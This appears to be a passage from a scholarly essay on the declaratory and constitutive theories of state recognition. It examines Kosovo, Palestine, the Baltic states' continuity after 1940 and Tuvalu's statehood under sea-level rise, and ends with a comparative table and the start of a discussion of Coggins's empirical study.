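Serbia has spent much of the time since then persuading governments to withdraw their recognition of Kosovo. Suriname recognized Kosovo in July 2016, and Serbia announced in October 2017 that Suriname had withdrawn its recognition. Palau withdrew in January 2019 and restored its recognition in October 2023. Sierra Leone withdrew in March 2020.

It is sometimes unclear whether a state has withdrawn recognition. In June 2018 a Liberian note annulled the country's recognition of Kosovo, but within days Liberia's foreign ministry denied that the country had revoked relations. In 2023 Serbia's president claimed that the Maldives had withdrawn recognition, which the Maldives denied. Under a US-brokered deal in 2020, Serbia suspended its campaign for withdrawals for a year, and Kosovo agreed not to apply to international organizations during that time.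 In November 2026 Kosovo's prime minister, Albin Kurti, was still urging Serbia's newly elected government to stop opposing recognition.

Article 6 of the Montevideo Convention makes recognition irrevocable, but Suriname and Palau are not parties to it. In 1936 the Institute of International Law, a private association of lawyers, proposed that full recognition would lose its effect only if the new state permanently lost one of the elements that had made it a state. Under this rule, a government could withdraw recognition from a country that had collapsed or merged with its neighbor. Kosovo has done neither, so Palau had no ground for withdrawing recognition.

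A declaratory theorist can accept that governments revise their opinions. If Suriname decided it had judged Kosovo's independence too hastily, its new opinion would be evidence about Kosovo just as its old one was. Either opinion would be weak evidence if it depended on what Belgrade or Pristina had offered. Under the strict constitutive theory, Kosovo stopped being a state for Palau in 2019 and became one again in 2023, much as Honduras could end and restore Taiwan's statehood in relation to itself. A rule that recognition cannot be withdrawn would avoid this, but it is hard to reconcile with Oppenheim's argument from consent.

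The campaign also makes it hard to count Kosovo's recognitions. Kurti claims more than 120, Serbia has put the number at 84, and outside counts are around 110. Klan Kosova's *Politika e Jashtme* (2026) reports that no more governments recognized Kosovo in 2026, after Kenya, Sudan, Syria and the Bahamas did so in 2025. The experts it interviewed blamed Serbian lobbying, geopolitics and Kosovo's political paralysis, which have little to do with whether Kosovo meets the criteria for statehood.

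### Palestine from Algiers to the Security Council

The Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) proclaimed a Palestinian state in Algiers on 15 November 1988, when it governed no territory. Israel had occupied the West Bank, East Jerusalem and the Gaza Strip since capturing them in 1967. Algeria was the first to recognize the new state, and about fifty countries followed, many of them Arab or allied with the Soviet Union, according to *Recognition of Palestine* (2025), a history by the UN information center UNRIC.

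The Oslo agreements of the 1990s created the Palestinian Authority, which governs parts of the West Bank. It runs civil affairs and policing in less than a fifth of that territory, while Israel keeps full control of about three-fifths. The Authority also ran Gaza until Hamas, a rival Islamist movement, expelled it in 2007.

Palestine applied for UN membership in 2011, but the Security Council's admissions committee could not agree on a recommendation. Some members objected that Hamas ruled about 40 percent of the population, so the Palestinian Authority did not effectively govern the territory it claimed. Others replied that Israel's occupation prevented the Authority from exercising full control.

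The Palestinians then turned to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. On 29 November 2012, the Assembly voted 138 to 9, with 41 abstentions, to make Palestine a "non-member observer State" (Resolution 67/19). The Holy See has the same status, and Switzerland had it before 2002. The new status gave Palestine no vote, but it opened the way to treaties that any state may join.

On 18 April 2024, twelve members of the Security Council voted to recommend Palestine for full UN membership. Britain and Switzerland abstained, and the United States vetoed the resolution, saying it did not oppose Palestinian statehood but thought it should come from negotiations with Israel. Three weeks later the General Assembly declared by 143 votes to 9 that Palestine was qualified for membership and asked the Council to reconsider. France and Australia voted in favor but did not recognize Palestine until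 sixteen months later, so Bertamini (2024) reads too much into the Assembly vote by treating it as recognition by a vast majority of states.

France, Britain, Canada, Portugal and several smaller European states were among those that recognized Palestine in September 2025. The Times of Israel's *A year after Western recognition, Palestinians see little progress toward statehood* (2026) counts ten new recognitions and a total of around 157, but the total is uncertain. Politis' *Most of UN Now Recognises the State of Palestine* reports that on the day France announced its recognition, the news agency AFP counted at least 151 and was waiting for three African governments to confirm theirs. NDTV reported that AFP's total in July had been 142, after it removed the Czech Republic, Hungary, Malta and Papua New Guinea from older lists. Czechoslovakia and Hungary had recognized Palestine under communist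 rule, but the Czech Republic voted against Resolution 67/19 in 2012, so it would be odd to count it as a recognizing state.

### Government under occupation

Palestine easily meets the criterion of population. Its borders are in dispute, but the tribunal in the gas company case held that a state does not need settled borders, and most recognizing governments refer to the lines that existed before the 1967 war. As with Kosovo, the criterion of government is harder to meet. The Palestinian Authority controls a small part of the West Bank, Israel controls the borders, and The Times of Israel describes a severe fiscal crisis at the Authority that Israel has partly caused.

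In the summer of 2025, the international lawyers Guglielmo Verdirame and Marko Milanovic debated whether Britain could lawfully recognize Palestine. Verdirame argued that Palestine did not meet the Montevideo criteria, so recognition would violate international law. Milanovic argued that it would not.

The usual reply to the objection about control is that Israel may not benefit from its own wrong. In July 2024 the International Court of Justice advised that Israel's continued presence in the occupied territory is unlawful, and that occupation gives Israel no sovereignty there. It seems unfair to deny Palestinian statehood because another state unlawfully prevents the Palestinians from governing. However, this reply does not establish statehood, because the wrong may entitle the Palestinians to compensation without giving them the control they lack.

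Practice on self-determination gives Palestine a better argument. When a colonial people claimed independence, other states often required very little control over territory before accepting the claim. Guinea-Bissau's independence movement declared a state in September 1973, while Portuguese troops still held the main towns. The General Assembly welcomed its independence within weeks and described the Portuguese presence as an illegal occupation. The case resembles Palestine's, except that the movement governed much of the countryside and Portugal accepted its independence a year later.

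The legal scholar John Quigley argues that Palestine has been a state since the British mandate, when it made treaties, including one with Britain. If so, occupation only interrupted an existing state's control. But Britain conducted Palestine's foreign relations during the mandate. The mandate also covered what is now Israel, so it is unclear whether the state the PLO proclaimed in 1988 is the same entity.

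A separate problem with Verdirame's conclusion about recognition is that the rule against premature recognition protects a parent state. Israel is not Palestine's parent state, since it has no title to the West Bank or Gaza, and Jordan, which had annexed the West Bank, gave up its claim in 1988. Even if Palestine fails the test of effective government, it is hard to say which state the recognizing governments wronged, so their decision was lawful, though not necessarily correct.

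Finck (2016), in *The State Between Fact and Law*, takes a constitutive view of such cases, arguing that effective government never produces statehood without recognition. On this view, recognition can compensate for weak effectiveness where the legal context supports the claim, but not for a lack of independence. Palestine is a hard case for this view because its borders, airspace and tax revenue are largely under another state's control, so it is not independent in fact. Finck would have to either discount dependence that results from unlawful occupation or conclude that Palestine, which about 157 UN members recognize, is not a state.

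He also reads the fourth Montevideo criterion as a reason to require recognition. A government may be able to deal with other states, as Somaliland's is, but only existing states can decide to treat those dealings as relations under international law. That is true of Crawford's optional relations, but it does not follow that basic rights, such as the right not to be invaded, depend on recognition.

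### The International Criminal Court's narrow answer

The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for war crimes and similar offenses, had to decide whether Palestine was a state because the court's jurisdiction usually depends on statehood. Article 12 of the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, lets it try crimes committed on the territory of a state that is party to the treaty.

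The Palestinian government first tried to accept the court's jurisdiction in 2009. In April 2012 the prosecutor declined to proceed, saying that UN bodies or the treaty's members had to determine whether Palestine was a state. The General Assembly adopted Resolution 67/19 that November. In January 2015 Palestine deposited its accession to the Rome Statute, and the Secretary-General accepted it because his practice is to follow the Assembly on whether an entity is a state.

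In February 2021 a three-judge panel ruled by majority that the International Criminal Court (ICC) had jurisdiction over Gaza and the West Bank, including East Jerusalem. The majority reasoned that Palestine had joined the Rome Statute by the proper procedure and therefore counted as a state for the purposes of Article 12. They did not apply the Montevideo criteria, and they said they had no power to settle Palestine's statehood for the international community or to fix its borders. Judge Péter Kovács dissented because he thought the judges had to ask whether Palestine was really a state. Israel, which is not a party to the Statute, has continued to contest the court's jurisdiction.

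Seven members of the ICC, among them Germany and Australia, told the judges that Palestine was not a state. The majority replied that because none of them had challenged Palestine's accession at the time, they were bound to treat it as a member whatever they thought of its statehood. Kilibarda similarly says that UN membership binds states that refuse recognition.

In both the ICC's ruling on Palestine and the 2010 opinion on Kosovo, the judges found a question they could answer without deciding who is a state. The ICC's answer had more practical effect because it allowed crimes in Palestine to be investigated, which is one of the things a territory gains if it is a state. Yet the ruling offers little support for either theory. The Assembly's vote gave Palestine access to the treaty, which seems to fit the constitutive theory, but the judges limited the resulting status to that treaty.

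### What the recognizing states disagree about

Governments that recognize Palestine do not all mean the same thing by it. Algeria recognized a state that it believed the PLO had founded in 1988. Britain acted in 2025 "to protect the viability of a two-state solution", according to the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK formally recognises Palestinian State* (2025). Two months earlier Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had said that Britain would recognize Palestine unless Israel took substantive steps, though nothing Israel did in those two months could have changed whether Palestine met the criteria for statehood.

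Starmer's words on the day of recognition are even harder to read as a report of fact. According to TRT World's *UK, Canada, Australia formally recognise Palestine ahead of UNGA meeting* (2025), he spoke of a secure Israel alongside a viable Palestinian state and added, "At the moment, we have neither." The British government evidently recognized Palestine to help bring about something that did not yet exist, though its lawyers could argue that a state can exist without being viable.

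Some governments attached conditions to the steps that would follow recognition. President Macron said that France could open an embassy once Hamas had freed its hostages and a ceasefire was in place, according to TRT World's *Belgium, Malta, Andorra, Monaco and Luxembourg recognise Palestinian state at UN meeting*. This is consistent with the declaratory theory, since embassies are optional. Belgium went further and postponed the legal effect of its recognition until the hostages were free and Hamas had no part in government, so some lists of recognizing states leave it out.

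The recognizing states also disagree about whether Palestinians are stateless. A 1954 convention defines a stateless person as someone whom no state considers its national "under the operation of its law". In *Recognition of Palestine, the International Law of Statelessness, and International Refugee Law* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Eric Fripp divides nationality into three conditions: there must be a state, it must consider the person its national, and it must do so under its own law. Recognition of Palestine can satisfy only the first. Because Palestine has no nationality law, he concludes that Palestinians without another nationality are still stateless and that governments which treat them otherwise are mistaken.

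The mistake can matter a great deal to a woman from Nablus who asks for asylum in Europe. If officials record her as a Palestinian national, they ask whether she fears persecution in her country of nationality. If they record her as stateless, they ask whether she fears it in the country where she used to live, and she may also qualify for the travel document and easier path to citizenship that the 1954 convention provides. Two governments that both recognize Palestine could classify her differently.

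Fripp's argument seems right, but it does not count against Palestinian statehood. Israel declared independence in 1948 and did not pass its nationality law until 1952, and nobody infers that it was not a state in between. The argument does limit what recognition can do, because a foreign government can treat Palestine as a state but cannot enact the legislation that would make anyone a Palestinian citizen.

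Recognition has not yet given the Palestinian Authority control either. The Times of Israel reports that a year after the Western recognitions, settler violence and restrictions on movement had increased and the Authority was weaker. Worster expected acquired rights to strengthen a new government. Palestine is so far a counterexample, though its government may still grow stronger over a longer period.

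### How many recognitions are enough?

A defender of the collective version has to choose a threshold. Here is what some obvious choices would mean for a body of 193 members.

| Threshold | Kosovo | Palestine |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (97) | A state on the usual count of 110, but not on Serbia's count of 84 | A state |
| Two-thirds (129) | Not a state, even on Kosovo's own count | A state |
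| Four-fifths (155) | Not a state | A state at 157, but not at the 151 that AFP could confirm |
| Admission to the UN | Not a state | Not a state |

Kosovo's statehood under the first threshold depends on whether several disputed withdrawals of recognition count, and Palestine's under the third depends on letters from a few foreign ministries. Existing states would owe either one a duty not to use force only if the list of recognitions that put it over the threshold were correct, and nobody has the authority to keep that list.

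It is also unclear why each state's recognition should count equally. Most people in the world live in states that do not recognize Kosovo, including China, India, Indonesia and Brazil. A defender of equal counting could reply that states are legally equal, so Palau's recognition counts as much as India's. That answer is reasonable, but it gives Serbia a good reason to focus its diplomatic effort on very small countries.

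The number of recognizing states is also a poor guide to which claims to statehood lawyers doubt. According to UNRIC, 165 UN members recognize Israel, only eight more than recognize Palestine. Yet few lawyers doubt that Israel is a state, while many doubt that Palestine is. Israel governs its territory and belongs to the UN, and the comparison cannot show which of these facts explains the difference. It does suggest that the eight extra recognitions don't explain it.

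Bertamini thinks that very broad recognition might be an exception to the declaratory theory, though he does not propose how many states would be enough. He notes that slightly more states supported Palestine in May 2024 than had condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and that hardly any cause gets more support. If customary law comes from what states do and accept as law, it would be strange for practice this broad to have no effect on the law of statehood.

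This is the best argument for letting a majority create a state, but it has a weakness that Bertamini partly admits. To change the custom, the recognizing governments would have to believe that their recognition *makes* Palestine a state, but several of them referred to population, territory and government as if those had already made it one. Others, like Britain, gave mainly political reasons. Fripp therefore claims more modestly that recognition by four-fifths of UN members may not create a state but indicates a powerful consensus that Palestine meets the criteria. Even this overstates the consensus, given what Starmer said.

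Bertamini also argues that recognition this wide removes the danger of relative statehood, because so few states withhold it. But those states include Israel, whose army is in the territory, and the United States, Israel's main ally. The earlier example of C and E showed that relativity does most harm when the hostile neighbor refuses recognition, and the number of friendly states does not change that.

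States that do not recognize Palestine do not treat the majority's recognition as binding on them. In 2014 the United States, Canada and Israel each notified the UN that they did not consider themselves in treaty relations with Palestine under conventions it had just joined. Israel took the same position when Palestine filed a complaint against it under the convention on racial discrimination, but in 2019 the committee that supervises the convention accepted the complaint. It reasoned that human rights treaties protect people and are not merely exchanges of promises between governments. Israel therefore could not exclude treaty relations with Palestine under this convention, but the committee based that conclusion on the kind of treaty involved, not on how many states recognized Palestine.

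### Can one veto withhold statehood?

UN admission is a more attractive threshold than any number of recognitions because it has a procedure and a date, and its result binds members. But any permanent member of the Security Council can block it. If admission completes a state's creation, as Hillgruber holds, the United States alone can keep Palestine from becoming a state in relation to all others, and Russia could do the same to Kosovo, which has never applied. It is odd to call this process collective when one member can stop what all the others want.

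Past vetoes do not support that reading. China vetoed Bangladesh's application in August 1972, when dozens of governments already recognized it, and allowed its admission two years later. Hardly anyone concludes that Bangladesh was not a state during those two years. The American veto in 2024 kept Palestine from voting in the General Assembly, but it did not remove Palestine from the ICC or prevent ten more governments from recognizing it.

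A veto can still seriously harm a borderline case. A permanent member that blocks admission denies the applicant the one status that other UN members would have to accept, so hesitant governments can keep putting off a decision. That may be decisive if the facts are unclear, as they are for Palestine. It would matter much less to a country with Taiwan's level of control, whose claim can rest on the facts.

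### Is statehood simply relative?

The strict constitutive theory looks more realistic here than it did in the example of C and E. One could say that Kosovo and Palestine are each a state for some governments and not for others. Kosovo has an embassy in Berlin but none in Madrid. Palestine has treaty relations with Norway but, according to Washington, none with the United States. Finck himself admits that a constitutive theory gives no definite answer where states are divided, and he describes both Kosovo and Palestine as partway through a process.

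The governments involved do not treat statehood as relative to each recognizing state. Serbia says that Kosovo's declaration of independence had no effect on anyone, not that Kosovo is a state for Albania and part of Serbia for Spain. In 2014 the United States told the UN that Palestine did not *qualify* as a sovereign state, a claim that France could contradict. If statehood were relative, the two sides would have nothing to disagree about. The governments could all be mistaken about the nature of statehood, but, as with Rhodesia, a belief that nearly all governments share is evidence about the law.

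How the non-recognizing states treat basic rights would be better evidence, but it is hard to interpret here because other rules protect each territory from its most dangerous neighbor whether or not it is a state. Germany and Japan do not recognize Palestine, yet they deny that Israel may annex the West Bank, because the law of occupation and the Palestinians' right to self-determination forbid it. Spain regards Kosovo as part of Serbia, but Serbia could not lawfully send its army back while Resolution 1244 and the NATO-led force remain in place.

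## The Baltic states and Tuvalu: statehood that continues without its factual basis

Governments disagree about whether Kosovo and Palestine have become states. The two theories also need to explain when a state stops existing, and the declaratory theory seems to have difficulty doing this. If a government's control over a territory and its people makes an entity a state, a state that loses this control should cease to be one. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania lost it completely in 1940, but in 1991 most governments treated them as the same three states that had existed before the war. Tuvalu, a Pacific island country that the sea may eventually cover, hopes to remain a state even if it loses all its land.

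### The presumption of continuity

Lawyers presume that an established state continues to exist even when it loses its effective government, so anyone who claims that it has ended must show why. Somalia had no functioning central government for most of the 1990s, yet it kept its UN membership and its debts, and its neighbors gained no right to divide its land. During the Second World War, the governments of Norway and Poland kept making treaties from London while Germany occupied their countries. When Iraq announced in August 1990 that it had annexed Kuwait, the Security Council declared the annexation void the next day.

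The presumption can be overcome. East Germany ended in 1990 when it joined West Germany, and Yugoslavia ended by breaking up, although Serbia and Montenegro claimed to continue it. The presumption is easiest to defend when the loss of control looks temporary, as it did for Norway and Kuwait, whose allies were ready to fight for them. It is much harder to defend for the Baltic states, because no country was going to war for Latvia in 1960 and the Soviet Union looked permanent.

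### The annexation of 1940

In 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union secretly divided eastern Europe, and the three Baltic states ended up in the Soviet share. The Soviet Union obtained military bases there that autumn. In June 1940 it demanded new governments and free entry for its troops, and it occupied all three countries within days. In the July elections, voters could choose only from a single approved list of candidates. On 21 July the new parliaments asked to join the Soviet Union, which admitted the three countries in early August.

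The Soviet government maintained that the three peoples had joined voluntarily, but an election held under occupation with only one list of candidates is poor evidence of consent. It could also argue that it had not broken the 1928 treaty renouncing war, because the three governments gave way without fighting and the treaty did not mention threats. That defense did not apply to its separate treaties with each country, in which it had promised to respect their territory and independence.

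On 23 July 1940 Sumner Welles, the acting US Secretary of State, condemned the "devious processes" by which a powerful neighbor was destroying the independence of the three Baltic republics. The Welles Declaration does not mention recognition, but American governments treated it as a refusal to recognize the annexation, in line with Stimson's policy on Manchukuo. President Roosevelt had frozen Baltic assets in the United States a week earlier so that the Soviet Union could not collect them.

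The Latvian and Lithuanian legations in Washington and the Estonian consulate in New York stayed open for the next 51 years, funded partly by those frozen assets. Their diplomats issued passports and looked after the property of citizens abroad. Ernst Jaakson, who ran the Estonian consulate from 1965, became Estonia's ambassador in 1991. The United States did not recognize a government in exile for any of the three, so these diplomats represented states that had no government.

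Germany and Sweden accepted the annexation within a year, and Sweden handed Baltic gold over to the Soviet Union. Britain refused to recognize the annexation in law but accepted that the Soviet Union was in control, and in the late 1960s it used Baltic gold in London to settle British claims against the Soviet Union. Australia recognized the annexation in 1974, but its next government reversed the decision in 1975.

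### Restoration in 1991

Lithuania announced in March 1990 that it was restoring its independence, and Estonia and Latvia completed the restoration of theirs during the failed Moscow coup of August 1991. On 27 August the European Community welcomed the restoration of the sovereignty and independence that the three states had lost in 1940. The United States resumed diplomatic relations with them. The UN admitted them as new members in September, but this is little evidence for or against continuity because they had never been members before.

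Whether the Baltic states were old states or new ones made a practical difference. Estonia and Latvia restored citizenship to people who had been citizens in 1940 and to their descendants, which left several hundred thousand Soviet-era settlers and their children in each country without it. All three states refused to share the Soviet Union's debts because they regarded themselves as victims of Soviet occupation, not as successors to the Soviet Union. Continuity did not, however, return to Estonia the land beyond its present border that Soviet Russia had accepted as Estonian in 1920.

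The American record suggests that governments did not simply make up the continuity in 1991 as a courtesy to three popular new democracies. Throughout the Soviet period, the United States kept listing its prewar treaties with the Baltic states as in force and accepting their diplomats. Still, the statehood that continued was very limited. In 1965 Latvia could own a bank account in New York but could not protect anyone in Riga. On Talmon's view, Rhodesia was in the opposite position, because it controlled its territory but lacked the rights of a state.

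### Illegality, recognition or both?

The Soviet annexation of the Baltic states was unlawful, and many governments continued to recognize those states, so the Baltic case alone cannot show whether the illegality or the recognition preserved their statehood. Comparing it with other annexations helps.

| State annexed | Was the annexation unlawful? | Did other governments go on recognizing the state? | What happened later |
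|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia, 1921 | Soviet Russia broke a treaty with Georgia, but no general rule yet banned conquest | Hardly any after the first few years | Most governments treated it as a new state after 1991 |
| Ethiopia, 1936 | Yes | Some, but Britain and France accepted the annexation in 1938 | The same state, restored in 1941 |
| Austria, 1938 | Yes | Very few | The same state, restored in 1945 |
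| Baltic states, 1940 | Yes | Many, at least in law | The same states, restored in 1991 |

Austria's case suggests that a state can survive an unlawful annexation even if nearly everyone accepts the annexation at the time. But Austria was gone for only seven years, and the Allies decided to restore it while at war with Germany. A constitutive theorist could say that they revived an extinct state and called it continuity. Georgia lacked both lasting recognition and the protection of a general ban on conquest, so its case does not show which of the two mattered. An unlawful annexation that lasted fifty years and that every other government accepted would settle the question, but there does not seem to be one.

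I think the most plausible explanation is that illegality and recognition mattered at different times. Because the annexation was unlawful, it did not end the three states in 1940. But a state that takes land unlawfully may still acquire title to it by holding it long enough without protest. The American refusal to recognize the annexation was a protest that lasted half a century, and it helped prevent Soviet control from becoming title. This fits the declaratory theory better than the strict constitutive one, under which Latvia ceased to exist for Australia in 1974 and existed again the next year. Sweden's conduct also fits the declaratory theory better. It repaid the gold after 1991, although under the strict constitutive theory the Baltic states had ceased to exist for Sweden when it gave the gold away. But the repayment may have been only a gesture of goodwill.

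### Tuvalu's claim to permanent statehood

Latvia now cites this history on Tuvalu's behalf. In its *Joint Communiqué on the Reaffirmation of Diplomatic Relations* with Tuvalu (2024), Latvia mentions its "experience of continuing statehood" since 1918 and says it is ready to keep recognizing Tuvalu even if it loses its land to the sea or its people have to leave. Latvia made the same connection a month later when it spoke at the UN for all three Baltic states (Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Statement on Sea-Level Rise in Relation to International Law*, 2024).

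The comparison is imperfect. The Baltic peoples mostly stayed where they were, on land that they could one day govern again. Nobody is trying to replace Tuvalu's government, but the country consists of nine low coral islands, and if it loses them it will probably not get them back. Tuvalu also has no conqueror. The University of East Anglia's *Detailed state practice concerning small island statehood futures* includes Antigua and Barbuda's argument that it is as if the islands' land were "being invaded" through what other states do or fail to do. Some emissions may well be unlawful, but no polluter claims title to Tuvalu, so there is no claim that other states could refuse to recognize, as they did with Manchuria and the Baltic states.

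Tuvalu has tried to secure its status through its 2023 constitution, which provides that the state "shall remain in perpetuity in the future, notwithstanding the impacts of climate change" (Constitute Project, *Tuvalu 2023*, 2023). The constitution also defines the country's area by baseline coordinates, which stay fixed when the shoreline moves. According to Devpolicy's *Tuvalu constitution updated* (2023), which the Tuvaluan politician Simon Kofe co-wrote, this should strengthen Tuvalu's legal standing.

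A country cannot bind other governments by amending its own constitution. If it could, Ian Smith could have made Rhodesia a state by decree. But the amendment does remove the doubt that Crawford had about Taiwan, because it makes clear that Tuvalu claims to be a state. That claim also matters for the sea around the islands. A coastal state has exclusive rights to fish and minerals up to 200 nautical miles from its coast, and fishing licenses are one of Tuvalu's main sources of income. If Tuvalu ceased to be a state, foreign fleets might claim the right to fish there without paying.

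### The Falepili Union with Australia

Australia was the first country to accept Tuvalu's claim in a binding treaty, the Falepili Union. The treaty entered into force on 28 August 2024, according to *Australia-Tuvalu Falepili Union treaty*, a page by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT). In Article 2, both countries recognize that "the statehood and sovereignty of Tuvalu will continue" despite sea-level rise (DFAT's *Treaty text Falepili Union*). Australia also promises to help Tuvalu if another country attacks it, and to let Tuvaluans live, study and work in Australia. Australia set the number of places at 280 a year.

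In return, Tuvalu must obtain Australia's agreement to any arrangement with another state or entity on security matters, which include policing, ports, telecommunications and energy infrastructure. This could weaken Tuvalu's claim to independence. DFAT's *Explanatory memorandum Falepili Union between Tuvalu and Australia* states that the clause does not diminish Tuvalu's international standing, and that only a narrow set of arrangements would cause concern.

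Under Green's test, Australia does not dominate Tuvalu, because Tuvalu accepted the restriction by treaty and can end the treaty on twelve months' notice. That freedom would be worth much less if most Tuvaluans lived in Australia. Australia can also end the treaty on twelve months' notice, and neither party may take a dispute about it to a court, so Tuvalu cannot safely rely on this promise alone. Australia's statement would still be evidence of what it once thought the law was.

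### What the Court said in July 2025

The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what obligations states have in relation to climate change. Several participants in the proceedings argued that a strong presumption of continued statehood should apply if a state lost all its land and its population had to leave. The Court answered in a single sentence of its advisory opinion of 23 July 2025. It took the view that if an established state lost one of its "constituent elements", this "would not necessarily entail the loss of its statehood". The opinion does not list these elements.

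This helps Tuvalu less than it may seem to. The participants had asked about losing both territory and resident population, but the Court addressed the loss of only one element. Its words "not necessarily" leave open the possibility that a state would end in some circumstances. The Court mentioned the strong presumption only as the participants' view, and gave no reasons for its own view.

Scholars differ on how confidently to read the sentence. A commentary on Verfassungsblog treats it as the Court's statement of the presumption of continuity. *Concluding the Normative Synergy on State Continuity*, on EJIL: Talk!, emphasizes the Court's caution, a reading that fits the wording better. On that account, states agree that island states should survive but not on the legal means of ensuring it, and the Court may have wanted the limits of the idea worked out before it became law.

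According to Völkerrechtsblog's *The ICJ's Historic Nod to Self-Determination and Climate Change Impacts*, the judges' separate opinions show some disagreement about how self-determination, statehood and sea-level rise are related, and some judges thought the Court had not engaged with the question enough. Vice-President Julia Sebutinde wanted the Court to discuss self-determination more fully and to confirm in its formal conclusions that all states must take the measures necessary to protect that right. The Court said only that sea-level rise "is not without consequences" for the exercise of the right.

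### The International Law Commission's study

The International Law Commission had finished a longer study two months before. Its *Final report of the Study Group on sea-level rise* (2025) records strong support among states for the continuity of the countries most affected, including their membership of international organizations. The Commission bases continuity on a state's right to preserve its existence and territorial integrity and on its people's right to self-determination. It concludes that a population cannot lose the continuity of its state without its own consent.

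The debates behind these conclusions were less settled. The International Law Commission's *Sea-level rise in relation to international law* (2025) records that some members thought self-determination applied mainly to decolonization. Members also discussed whether to call continuity a principle or a presumption. One worry was that a presumption could require the threatened state to prove that it still existed. This worry is odd, because a presumption normally puts the burden of proof on whoever disputes it. But a rebuttable presumption does invite other states to argue that the threatened state no longer exists.

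Some members raised practical difficulties. A government without land has no physical area in which to enforce its laws, and it is unclear how other states would respect its sovereignty. Tuvalu could build platforms where its islands used to be, but under the law of the sea, artificial islands do not generate maritime zones of their own.

States have since gone further than the Court on continued statehood. On 24 September 2026 they approved the UN Declaration on Sea Level Rise by consensus, and the General Assembly endorsed it on 12 October. WAM's *World leaders approve UN Declaration on Sea Level Rise* (2026) describes it as containing a presumption in favor of continued statehood, and Down To Earth's *UN adopts first declaration on sea level rise* (2026) reports that the United States joined the consensus. According to Singh's *UN adopts sea-level rise declaration*, the text repeats the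 Court's sentence and also supports the state's continued existence, including its UN membership. But the declaration is not a treaty, and EJIL: Talk!'s *The UN Declaration on Sea Level Rise* (2026) points out that it states no legal ground for the presumption. Without an agreed ground, governments may later disagree about when Tuvalu's statehood would end.

### Criteria for creation and criteria for continuation

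A declaratory theorist can reply that the Montevideo criteria determine when a state begins, not whether it continues. Citizenship often works this way. A country may require an immigrant to live there for five years before she can become a citizen, but she does not lose her citizenship by later moving abroad. On this view, Latvia met the criteria when it became independent and did not have to keep meeting them to remain a state.

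According to the International Law Commission, most states that spoke in the UN's legal committee read Article 1 of the Montevideo Convention as setting criteria for becoming a state, not for remaining one. The article's wording does not clearly support them. It lists what a state "should possess", which a reader could easily take to describe states at all times. The Commission's own conclusion is narrower and more defensible: the article does not address continuity in the context of sea-level rise.

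There are also good reasons for treating the creation and continuation of states differently. An existing state has citizens who hold its nationality, debts to other countries and treaties with them, all of which would be thrown into doubt if it disappeared. If loss of control were enough to end a state, an invader could also escape its duties to its victim by conquering the whole country instead of a single province. These reasons do not depend on recognition, so a declaratory theorist can accept them without conceding anything to the constitutive theory.

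The reply makes the theory less simple. Statehood no longer depends on present facts alone, and the theorist needs a separate account of how states end, since otherwise every state would last forever. The International Law Commission's conclusion about consent suggests that a state continues until its people freely give it up or divide it. *State Continuity, Self-Determination and Sea-Level Rise* similarly argues that self-determination is a plausible basis for statehood even after an island is completely submerged. This account also covers the Baltic states, because their peoples never freely agreed to join the Soviet Union.

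The constitutive theory explains Tuvalu's survival much more simply, since Tuvalu remains a state for as long as other states keep recognizing it. Tuvalu's diplomacy seems to fit this theory, because it has been collecting promises of recognition while it still has land. But those promises would also be useful under the declaratory theory as evidence of what states accept as customary law, which is how the Commission uses such declarations. The collective version of the constitutive theory has a further advantage, because Tuvalu is already a UN member. The Charter has no procedure for removing a member that has lost its territory, and any permanent member of the Security Council could veto an expulsion, just as the veto now blocks Palestine's admission.

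On the constitutive theory, however, Tuvaluans would have no legal complaint if other governments stopped recognizing Tuvalu. On the declaratory theory they would have one, if the law contains the rule about consent. That rule becomes harder to apply over time. If most Tuvaluans' grandchildren are Australian citizens who have never seen the islands, it will be hard to say who can consent to ending the state. The Order of Malta, a Catholic order that lost its island to Napoleon in 1798, still exchanges ambassadors with more than a hundred countries, but few lawyers call it a state.

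## What the cases have in common and what decided them

The table covers each polity during the period when its status was in doubt. The last column gives the theory that explains the result with fewer added assumptions. Choosing between the theories is a matter of judgment, and the choice is closer in some rows than in others.

| Polity | Montevideo criteria met | Recognized by | Protection that followed | Simpler explanation |
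|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottoman Empire, to 1923 | All | European powers, as a state of lower rank | Treaties and envoys, but foreign courts stayed | Declaratory for statehood, constitutive for equal rank |
| Japan, 1858–1899 | All | The same powers, on similar terms | The same, until the foreign courts closed | As for the Ottoman Empire |
| Manchukuo | All except independent government | Japan and its allies, El Salvador and a few others | None apart from Japan's army | Declaratory |
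| Rhodesia | All, judged on control alone | Nobody | None; UN sanctions | Declaratory, if creation must be lawful |
| Transkei | Independence doubtful | South Africa | None outside South Africa | Declaratory |
| Croatia, 1991–92 | All, with control of about two-thirds | EC states, then most others | UN membership | Declaratory, narrowly |
| Bosnia, 1992 | Government held only part | EC states, the US, then most others | UN membership and access to the ICJ | Constitutive, collective version |
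| Taiwan | All, but its claim to statehood is equivocal | Twelve states | Substitutes for recognition; wide opposition to the use of force | Declaratory |
| Somaliland | Probably all | Israel | Little from abroad | Declaratory |
| Kosovo | All, at least since 2012 | About 110 UN members | A NATO-led force, but no UN seat | Declaratory |
| Palestine | Government holds only part | About 157 UN members | Access to treaties and the ICC | Neither |
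| Baltic states, 1940–91 | No government of their own | Many states, at least in law | Legations and some assets abroad | Declaratory, with a rule on continuity |
| Tuvalu | All, for now | UN members generally | Australia's treaty promise | Constitutive, if the land disappears |

The declaratory theory fits most of the cases better, though it sometimes needs an extra rule. The constitutive theory works best for Bosnia and Tuvalu, but only in its collective version. Protection did not closely follow the number of recognitions. Taiwan's government, recognized by twelve states, controls all the territory it needs to, while Palestine's, recognized by about 157, controls little of its own.

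These cases are unusual because lawyers study entities that met the criteria for statehood without being recognized, or were recognized without meeting them. Such cases can expose a weakness in a theory, but they cannot show how new states normally come about.

### Coggins's study of independence movements

The political scientist Bridget Coggins studied a much larger group of cases in *Friends in High Places* (2011), using a data set on secessionist movements and their recognition by the great powers between 1931 and 2000. Earlier models explained the birth of new states entirely by conditions inside the parent state. Coggins tested them against an international explanation in which governments use decisions about recognizing new states to advance their own interests.

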